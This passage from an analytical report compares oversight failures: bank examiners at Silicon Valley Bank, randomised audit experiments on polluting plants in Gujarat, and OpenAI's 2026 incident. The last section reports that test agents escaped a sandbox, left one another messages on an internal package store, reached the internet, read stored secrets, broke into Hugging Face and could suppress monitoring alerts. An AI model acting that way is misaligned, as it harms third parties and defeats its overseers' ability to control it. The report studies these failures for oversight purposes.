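Another explanation is that examiners spent too much effort on SVB's procedures and too little on its finances. The inspector general's review contains good evidence for this. In June 2022 the Federal Reserve's surveillance staff in Washington identified SVB as one of the banks with the largest unrealised losses on bonds, but the team supervising SVB did not shift its attention. One interviewee said the team had proposed an in-depth review of interest-rate risk but prioritised problems in governance and internal audit. An official in Washington said supervisors were highlighting weak risk management while more serious problems were emerging.

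The list of findings fits this account. Fifteen concerned technology, data security and suppliers, and seven of those were graded urgent. The only finding on interest-rate risk had the lower grade. The English hospital executives described a similar problem when they complained of overlapping demands.

It is less clear that the volume of findings distracted SVB itself. The April reviewers found that its board often treated the findings as a compliance exercise, possibly because it received so many. But executives' pay depended on short-term profits and not on any measure of risk, so they might have neglected a shorter list too.

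The distinction between process and finance is also hard to apply. All six liquidity findings concerned plans, tests, limits or oversight, yet they identified weaknesses that mattered in March 2023. At Texas City, an outdated data sheet had similarly proved to be a serious hazard. Examiners needed to connect the faulty stress test to the bank's shortage of cash, and fewer findings might not have led them to do so.

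### The narrower standard of 2026

The law firm Winthrop (2026) recounts that banks had complained for years that examiners issued too many MRAs with little connection to financial danger. In October 2025 two other federal supervisors proposed to narrow the standard for issuing MRAs: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. They adopted the final rule on 27 August 2026, and it takes effect on 2 November.

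Supervisors' strongest enforcement powers depend on showing an "unsafe or unsound practice", a term that no earlier regulation had defined. Under the new rule's definition, summarised in Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), the practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudence. It must also be likely to cause material financial harm to the bank, create a material risk of loss to the insurance fund, or have already caused such damage. According to Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs* (2026), the rule also sets a stricter standard for MRAs and requires examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies and processes. Examiners can still communicate lesser concerns as "supervisory observations".

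The American Action Forum (2026), a policy group, says the OCC and FDIC rule corrects examiners' excessive discretion. It argues that matters requiring attention (MRAs) are informal but often work as orders. Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve, which supervised SVB, did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance.

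The best evidence against a higher standard is in the April 2023 review, where staff said that the need for more proof had delayed action. SVB's liquidity findings are an example. In November 2021 the bank was profitable, deposits were growing rapidly and interest rates were near zero. Examiners could show that its stress test was poor, but showing that material harm was likely would have been much harder. Under a higher standard, they might have had to wait until the summer of 2022, when the shortfalls appeared.

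The same standard might have helped with SVB's bonds, since losses nearly as large as the bank's capital are clearly a material financial risk. It could have led examiners to review those losses before turning to another problem with computer access. But examiners would have needed to recognise the danger while the losses were still small. They had first raised their concerns about interest-rate risk as advisories, which are much like the observations the new rule allows, and SVB's managers had left the risk in place.

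## Pollution audits in Gujarat: experiments on who pays the auditor and whether the regulator acts

Investigators reconstructed the failures at Texas City, Fern Hollow and SVB afterwards, so those cases cannot show how much a different arrangement would have helped. For example, we cannot tell whether BP's auditors would have pressed harder if they had not worked for BP. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested such changes in two concurrent randomised experiments with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator. In one, they changed how industrial plants got their auditors and who paid them. In the other, the board inspected some plants more often.

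### Plants that bought their own audits

Gujarat's pollution board was responsible for about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court set up India's first system of third-party environmental audits, because inspections seemed to be failing. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air emissions and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

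The system had strong formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the board every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A plant that filed no report risked being closed and having its water and electricity cut off.

Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said that 10,000 to 15,000 could buy a report. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. An auditor who knew what result the client wanted could report it without testing, saving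 the laboratory fees and keeping the client.

The board gave the reports only a cursory review because it did not trust them. Manufacturers then went to court to have the audits abolished, complaining that the board never acted on them. In 2010 the High Court ruled against the manufacturers. It told the board to follow up on the reports and make sure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office", according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

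The order addressed only half of the problem. The reports were poor, which gave the board a reason not to read them, and plants had no reason to pay for good reports while nobody was reading them.

### Assigning, paying and checking the auditors

The audit experiment covered all 473 plants subject to audits by private firms in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. The researchers left 240 plants to hire auditors as before and changed the arrangements for the other 233 in 2009 and 2010.

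Each of the 233 plants had to use an auditor assigned to it at random. The auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Technicians from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these *backchecks* but not which plants the technicians would visit.

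In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant *p*, the researchers calculated

*d*ₚ = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / *σ*ₚ

where *σ*ₚ is the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, a measure of how widely they vary. They averaged the results for water pollutants and for air pollutants separately, then averaged those two figures. A score of 0 meant that the auditor matched the backchecks, and −1 meant that the auditor had understated pollution by one standard deviation. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay therefore stayed at 45,000.

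Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The researchers did not warn those auditors or pass the results to the board.

### Readings just below the limit

The false reports were easiest to see in the figures for airborne dust, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Where plants hired their own auditors, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. The auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but 59% were over it in the backchecks.

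The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the backchecks did not. The backchecks would have clustered there too if plants had spent just enough on filters to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants already met. The auditors also reported narrow passes for some very clean plants, perhaps because this was cheaper than measuring and documenting a low reading. The reports therefore did little to help the board tell clean plants from dirty ones.

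The next table gives approximate figures for eight air and water pollutants in the final audit season, calculated from the study's estimates.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Backcheck readings within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 29 points | 5 points |

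The new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. At plants with assigned auditors, 39% of the auditors' dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of backcheck readings.

Auditors arranged their visits in advance but the backchecks were unannounced, so some of the difference between audit and backcheck readings could come from plants switching on their filters for the auditor rather than from false readings. This is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because assigned auditors also made appointments, and most of the difference disappeared at the plants they audited.

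In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared audits by the same firm, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant the researchers had assigned to them than at a plant that had hired them. The experiment's effect therefore did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. This is the study's strongest evidence that the way plants chose and paid auditors caused false findings. It makes Pittsburgh's request for a say in choosing its bridge inspectors look riskier, although the city did not ask to buy a particular result.

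The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so it is harder to tell which mattered most. The pollution levels auditors reported fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. That suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed that season could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that, after a backcheck at one client plant, audit firms reported more accurately at all the plants that hired them.

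The parts also depend on one another. If a regulator paid auditors more but never checked their work, the auditors could keep the extra money and continue inventing readings. If it checked their work but let plants choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. If it assigned auditors at random but paid them a fee of 10,000 rupees, they could not afford the laboratory tests. A government that copied only the central payment might therefore not get an 80% improvement.

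### Which plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured the plants' emissions. The researchers left out plants that had also received extra inspections, to keep the two experiments separate. Pollution at plants with assigned auditors was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at the others. Most of the difference came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

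However, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen microbes use as they break down waste, helps to show how pollution could fall without more plants complying. At plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of 203, against a limit of 30. If a plant started at that average and its reading fell by 0.30 standard deviations, or about 61 milligrams per litre, it would still be at about 130, more than four times the limit.

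The improvement came mostly from roughly the dirtiest fifth of readings. A few very high readings at plants that hired their own auditors account for part of the average effect, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers thought those readings were genuine because the plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

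The board's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. Duflo and colleagues matched 8,627 of the board's inspections to 4,269 actions, which ranged from a letter to an order cutting off a plant's electricity. The board warned of closure or cut off the power in less than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit. Managers of the dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest audit.

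This pattern suggests that truthful reports change behaviour mainly where they can lead to a costly penalty. But the dirtiest plants may also have had the cheapest improvements left to make. The penalty records come from the board's own inspections, so they don't show how often it punished a plant because of an audit. Managers may have cleaned up because they expected the board to start using the reports.

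Better auditing did not lead more plants to file reports. Each year, about 30% of the plants with assigned auditors filed none, a share not reliably different from that of the other plants. Some of the plants that didn't file had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them, while others risked a penalty. Plants with extreme readings had the strongest reason to keep them from the board, because they had the most to lose.

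The researchers tentatively estimated the benefits of the new arrangements at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They called these figures far from definitive because the estimate of the harm from pollution was uncertain and the costs included only part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

### Doubling the number of inspections

The inspection experiment used government inspectors rather than auditors chosen by the plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how the researchers and the board doubled the inspection rate at one group of plants. The board had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing where to send its staff. Compliance at these plants rose only slightly.

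In the description of their replication data, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reject the explanation that the effect was weak because the board did not penalize the violations inspectors found. The record of penalties supports them. In the year before the audit experiment, the board had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants in that study.

Their explanation is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be very dirty. Half of all plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while the plants it thought dirtiest could receive ten. The extra visits were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose. Most of the violations they did find would have been too small to bring a costly penalty.

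Suppose 10 of 100 plants emit more than ten times the legal limit, and the board can make 20 more visits. If it chooses plants at random, an average of two visits will go to the 10 worst. If it knows which plants those are, it can visit each of them twice.

To estimate the value of the board's judgement, the researchers modelled a regulator that receives an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce it most. They estimated the model's main parameters from the experiment. In their simulations, inspections that the board assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

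That ratio depends on the model, including its assumption that officials choose plants to reduce pollution. Discretion would achieve less if officials avoided well-connected owners or distant sites. But the finding that random visits turned up fewer extreme violators does not depend on the model, and suggests the board's staff knew something useful about where to look.

Duflo and colleagues also concluded, however, that the board had poor information about plants' pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The audits could have supplied some of that information, but nearly three-quarters of the dust readings sat just below the limit, so officials could not use them to decide which plant to visit next. With accurate audits, the board could send inspectors to the worst plants, even if it never punished anyone based on an audit alone.

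Discretion also makes some mistakes hard to discover, because officials may rarely inspect a plant they wrongly believe is clean. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had a similar problem when their planning model allotted very little time to the bank's liquidity. Random inspection avoids this risk, so a regulator could choose most inspections itself and assign a small share at random to test its assumptions.

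The two experiments suggest different reasons why more auditing may achieve little. Under the old audit system, the findings were false. In the inspection experiment, government staff visited more plants, but many of those plants were unlikely to face a serious penalty. Neither experiment tested a regulator that never acts, so they cannot show directly what accurate findings would achieve under one. The small response among plants with moderate violations suggests that such findings would achieve little.

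### The audit rules of 2015

According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the audit study, the board's leaders approved changes to the audit system in 2012 and the board introduced them in January 2015. Under the new rules, the board assigns auditors at random, plants or the board pay a fee set in advance, and academic experts recheck the auditors' work. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment with prompting the reform. All four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network.

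It is less clear how closely the rules follow the experiment. IGC, another funder of the research, says in *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* that the new system uses a central pool "and/or" fixed fees. Some plants may therefore still pay their auditors directly, at a price they cannot negotiate. With random assignment, those auditors could not win repeat business by being lenient, but a plant could still pay late or offer a bribe. Neither 3ie nor IGC lists accuracy pay among the changes, although it had the best evidence of a separate effect of any part of the package.

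Adopting the rules does not show that audits stayed accurate. Duflo and colleagues measured the effects for only two years and warned that they might weaken, for example if backcheckers began to collude with auditors. The most direct test would be to compare auditors' reports from after 2015 with new, independent measurements.

### How far the results carry over

The method depended largely on being able to measure pollution twice. A second technician could sample the same pipe with the same equipment, and an auditor's pay could be based on the difference between the two results. The Telos finding that Texas City's staff feared a catastrophe would be much harder to backcheck, as would an examiner's opinion that a bank's stress test was too mild, because competent people can disagree about such things. If auditors' pay depended on agreeing with a second opinion, they might leave out findings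 that only they had noticed.

Backchecks would still suit parts of that work. A second inspector can clean the rust off a bridge's leg and measure the steel again, or test whether an alarm marked as repaired sounds. An audit could combine backchecks of these facts with other ways of reviewing its judgements.

Gujarat also had hundreds of fairly similar plants and dozens of audit firms, so almost any certified firm could audit any plant. Random assignment is harder when an auditor needs months to understand a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields such as financial accounting, where learning a client's books takes a lot of work. An industry with only a handful of companies, such as frontier AI, would also have too few cases for an experiment of this kind to detect a modest improvement. Frontier AI developers also still largely decide which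 outside assessors to admit.

Before the experiment, auditors worked for less than an honest audit cost, with almost no supervision. An industry that already pays its auditors properly and checks some of their work has less room to improve, so it would be optimistic to expect false reports there to fall by 80%.

Finally, the researchers worked with a regulator that already certified auditors, could require plants to accept the auditor assigned to them, and could close plants that violated the rules. Where no public body has those powers, an industry could still set up a common fund and let someone independent choose the auditors, but each company would have to agree to join, and those with the most to hide would have the most reason to stay out.

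## OpenAI in 2026: warnings that did not stop the tests before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated computing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI staff had seen agents break their restrictions in May and June, and two employees had warned executives that the company was not monitoring its tests properly.

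OpenAI's staff observed the agents accurately, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, whose findings were false because of how plants chose and paid them. But the staff's observations did not reach anyone who would stop the tests. The two employees' emails did reach top executives, who wanted the tests to stay on schedule. A better reporting channel might have helped with the observations, but not with the emails, because the executives had already received them.

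Most of what is known about the observations comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI risks, reviewed the agents' behaviour, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. But the account of staff decisions is OpenAI's own, and it does not name the people or teams involved.

### What staff knew between May and July

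ExploitGym, the test at the centre of the incident, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses on its public products, to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could reach Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted on its own network. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another there, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

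| Date | Who knew what | Whom they told | Who could have stopped the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not said | Presumably whoever ran the training; OpenAI names nobody |
| 27 June | Responders linked a network alert to ExploitGym agents and their message board | Unnamed colleagues, with advice that the test could continue | The on-call staff, or whoever took their advice |
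| 5–7 July | Responders found that Artifactory had an intruder with administrator powers; incident leaders did not know about the message board | JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the software flaw | Probably the incident leaders; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face knew about a break-in; OpenAI knew what Hugging Face had published | Hugging Face told the public; OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | OpenAI, but nobody there had made the connection |
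| 19–20 July | Responders traced a new alert to ExploitGym, then found Hugging Face credentials | Hugging Face and OpenAI's executives, then the public on 21 July | Responders, who began stopping the tests on 19 July |

The silence after 26 May probably made the hazard worse. While OpenAI was training the model that later led the attack, agents had both the message board and an unintended route to the internet. In its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI adds that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common over a training run that contributed to this model. If the team's observation had reached someone who could halt the training, OpenAI could have blocked the route before the model had so much practice at using it.

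On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries connections on many machines to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to agents taking the ExploitGym test and discovered that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Nobody else at OpenAI is known to have come as close to a complete finding before the attack. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop.

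OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. The reason may be that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so signs of hacking could look like the test working. NASA's engineers accepted scorched O-rings as normal only after several years of successful flights, but in a hacking test alarming behaviour is normal from the first day. The people on call therefore need a written list of what agents must not do even in such a test. The word "advised" suggests that someone else had the final decision, but OpenAI does not say who.

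The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had gained administrator powers. They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

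JFrog therefore heard about its flaw within about a day, while OpenAI's incident leaders had not taken in what responders had worked out more than a week earlier. Security teams have a well-established routine for telling a supplier about a flaw in its software, but OpenAI seems to have had nothing comparable for telling its own leaders that test agents were cooperating without permission.

The repairs fixed the fault responders had recorded but did not correct the agents' behaviour. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed, agents had reached the internet again. They had a new message board that afternoon.

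### Recognising the attack

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the attacker had reached its data. Nobody at OpenAI yet suspected that the attacker was a group of its own agents.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys and credentials for the monitoring tool itself. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

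A decision maker who orders a halt needs an accurate list of what is running. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version.

### Why the earlier signals did not add up

OpenAI divided the work sensibly, but as a result different people saw different parts of the problem. The team that saw the activity in May knew that an agent was breaking its restrictions. The responders on 27 June knew how ExploitGym agents were communicating, and those on 5 July knew that someone had taken over a shared service. Diane Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits this well, since leaders could miss the problem without anyone hiding it. OpenAI says that agent behaviour of this kind does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents.

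The responders on 5 July could have searched for earlier alerts that mentioned Artifactory. That search should have found the alert of 27 June, which concerned the same service and test. OpenAI does not say whether anyone ran such a search, whether the two groups of responders overlapped or how the first group recorded its investigation.

A halt on 27 June might not have prevented the attack by itself. OpenAI interrupted its cyber tests in early July but then resumed them in an environment that agents could still escape. To prevent the attack, someone would have had to keep the tests stopped until staff understood how and why the agents were cooperating. That would have delayed work on the models, so the decision probably needed someone more senior than the person on call.

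OpenAI's two accounts also differ in emphasis. In the blog post, OpenAI mentions the May observation and says that the leaders responding in July did not become aware of it. But the post's timeline, which lists 16 events from 26 June to 4 July, omits the 27 June alert and the advice to continue. Someone reading only the post could conclude that one team's observation had not been passed on. The technical report shows that security responders later saw the same kind of activity, understood much of it and let the test run.

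### Warnings that executives turned down

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no new security measures. The New York Times, whose reporters had seen the messages, published this account on 29 September 2026, and DT Next reprinted it in full as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The article does not date the emails or name the executives who received them.

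This was a refusal rather than a stall, because people with authority received the warning and answered it. But the reported answer was about the schedule and did not address whether the monitoring was good enough or what could happen if it was not. If the executives had written down which tests would run without monitoring, for how long, and who had accepted the risk, a board member could have questioned the decision.

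OpenAI's account supports the employees on the main point. The company had automated monitors that checked a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. These monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests behind the Hugging Face attack.

The executives may have had only a general concern to weigh. If the employees wrote before late May, nobody had yet reported seeing an agent reach the internet without permission. If they wrote later, the published accounts don't show that they or the executives knew about that observation. When a release date is close, it is easy to postpone acting on a warning that monitoring is thin. Including the May observation in the email would have made that much harder, so the lack of escalation may have made it easier for the executives to refuse.

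OpenAI employees had earlier warned about a different danger. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a November Reuters article carried by NDTV, reported that staff had complained since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 that outsiders could easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Five people familiar with the matter said that employees had raised the problem with top leaders and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. A spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, replied that OpenAI invested heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working.

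Those complaints were about spies and thieves rather than escaping agents, so they do not show that anyone foresaw the July attack. But they make it harder to believe that direct access to directors would have been enough, because a board can hear a complaint and leave it to management, which may have already rejected it.

Another spokesman, Drew Pusateri, gave OpenAI's main reply to the New York Times, saying that the company took concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting safety issues and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. He did not dispute the emails in the remarks the article quotes. The two employees had already reached the people they needed to persuade, so the internal channels would not have solved their problem.

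### Reports from outside researchers

Independent security researchers said OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports too. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had used a model made by Anthropic, a rival developer, to help find a way into OpenAI's systems. Hacktron's researchers said the flaw could have let them read employees' messages. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a shared chat channel that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500.

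In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit group, reported a flaw that could expose all of a user's ChatGPT conversations on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, one of its analysts, said the report stalled in OpenAI's official programme for reporting flaws. It reached the right engineers only after he wrote to Stuckey and to friends at the company, who responded well. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500. Pusateri said OpenAI had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported.

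Both findings eventually got the attention of someone at OpenAI who could act. But Wardle got through because he knew people there, and a researcher without such contacts might have waited much longer. Stuckey's first reaction to Hacktron resembled that of the comfort-seeking managers in English hospitals, who dismissed critical staff as whiners, though his apology shows that he reconsidered.

On 3 November OpenAI announced that it was more than quadrupling its rewards for critical findings and would pay up to $172,000 for exceptional ones. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reproduces the post. The higher rewards should attract more reports, which could lengthen the queue unless OpenAI also has enough people to sort them.

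### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

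Bonta blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged conduct. None of the allegations had been tested in court when The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* covered the filing. Later that week, Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*.

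According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control, so an agent that opened a forbidden web page and a group of agents that broke into another company might each count once. Bonta's office has also used the phrase "at least 80 cyber incidents", which may not mean the same thing. The New York Times had counted only a dozen or so incidents in September, but without descriptions of the others, the higher figure gives little indication of how dangerous they were.

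California says it asked for those descriptions and did not get them. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. If this is accurate, an oversight body knew how many failures there had been but could not tell who at OpenAI had known about each one or what they had done. Pusateri said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. He also pointed to the company's detailed technical report and the independent one.

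OpenAI's own alert came only after the attack on Hugging Face was over. According to OpenAI's technical report, it came three days after Hugging Face published its disclosure, and the two companies confirmed the connection by comparing evidence on 20 July. The complaint gives a simpler account, in which OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack.

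The best way to prevent another attack depends on whether OpenAI missed the signs or ignored them, though a court may not need to decide which. If staff missed the signs, OpenAI needs better monitoring and a way to connect reports. If managers understood the signs and ignored them, it needs someone independent of the release schedule who can overrule those managers.

### New rules for stopping a test

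As its main repair, OpenAI is adding rules to its existing plan for AI safety incidents to cover what it calls *misalignment*, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. The rules will define which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised cooperation between agents. They will also set which teams must respond, who may pause a test and who may approve restarting it. The rules on pausing and restarting are especially relevant to the events of 27 June and 7 July.

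OpenAI has also extended chain-of-thought monitoring to all training and testing that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This rule puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to continue, so inconclusive data should lead to a pause. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers had to defend their advice to wait, and inconclusive data counted against them. OpenAI's rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, because responders had established that the agents' activity was real, but only if someone had put the alert in the most severe class. Pittsburgh's experience with priority 2 repairs shows how much can depend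 on how a problem is graded.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, which cites Reuters. This could help outsiders connect incidents that look minor on their own. In July, OpenAI had disclosed its role in the attack a day after recognising it, but its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days later because the company was still investigating, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported. The lawsuit suggests California does not think the new openness is enough.

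The third element is oversight by directors. When it first disclosed the attack, OpenAI (2026) said that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. The committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and is separate from the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that advises executives. Both groups already existed, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee heard about the activity in May or June, or about the employees' emails.

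OpenAI's listed changes to incident response do not include a rule for when a case must go to the committee. BP's board also had a safety committee, which relied on reports that managers had shortened. If OpenAI's executives decide which incidents the directors hear about, the directors may learn from a newspaper about the next manager who rejects a staff recommendation to pause. A simple safeguard would be to send the directors every such case.

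### Early evidence on whether the repairs work

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system would have paged security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running in July. This is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI knew what to look for when it made the estimate. It had improved its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident for its reviews of past runs, and future agents may behave differently.

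An earlier page would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but the test continued.

OpenAI's safeguards failed again in September, but this time a warning from staff changed the release schedule. The company disclosed that its newest model had broken through new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found other unauthorised access that nobody had noticed at the time. It then paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns raised by its researchers.

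This is the best sign so far that OpenAI is taking warnings more seriously. But it came two months after a public disaster and in the same month as a state investigation, when ignoring researchers would have been unusually risky. It is less certain that executives would make the same choice without those pressures and with a competitor about to release a better model.

A worse problem with the monitoring became public in October. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint says OpenAI had reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The 30-minute rule begins with a page to staff, so an agent that can block the page can keep the rule from applying. OpenAI plans tools that would end a test automatically if staff do not respond, but those will not help if no alert goes out. A separate system would have to check that the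 monitor is still working and stop the test when it is not.

OpenAI also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. That is a large commitment if the figure is right, but it shows effort rather than results. It would be more useful to know how long OpenAI took to pause after each severe alert (five and a half hours on 19 July) and how often staff advised a pause and were overruled. OpenAI could publish both figures without revealing how to defeat its defences.

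### Other laboratories and the effect of hindsight

OpenAI says California seems to be singling it out for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found, the Associated Press reported. The objection has some merit, since Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped testing environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge, according to the New York Times article in DT Next. OpenAI had the largest known number of troubling incidents, but a company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more. Silicon Valley Bank's count of findings rose partly for the same reason.

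Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and a critic of OpenAI's safety practices, told the newspaper that the trouble was "in some sense" specific to the company. He blamed bad security and careless training, but said other AI companies were not much better. Nobody has published enough about the other companies' internal warnings to compare how they handled them.

The argument is stronger as a point about AI models than about OpenAI's management. Every developer may struggle to train agents that stay within their limits, but that does not mean every developer would have advised continuing on 27 June or answered the two employees with a release date. If escapes are common across the industry, staff should have been quicker to take one seriously.

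Hindsight also makes it harder to judge the response to the early signals. OpenAI's blog post concedes that, in hindsight, some of them "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report published the same day says "could have". Investigators started from the attack and looked back for signs of it. They have not said how many other alerts the on-call staff handled that month, or how many looked equally worrying and came to nothing. OpenAI also describes the attack as the first known case of its kind, so responders had no known earlier case to compare it with.

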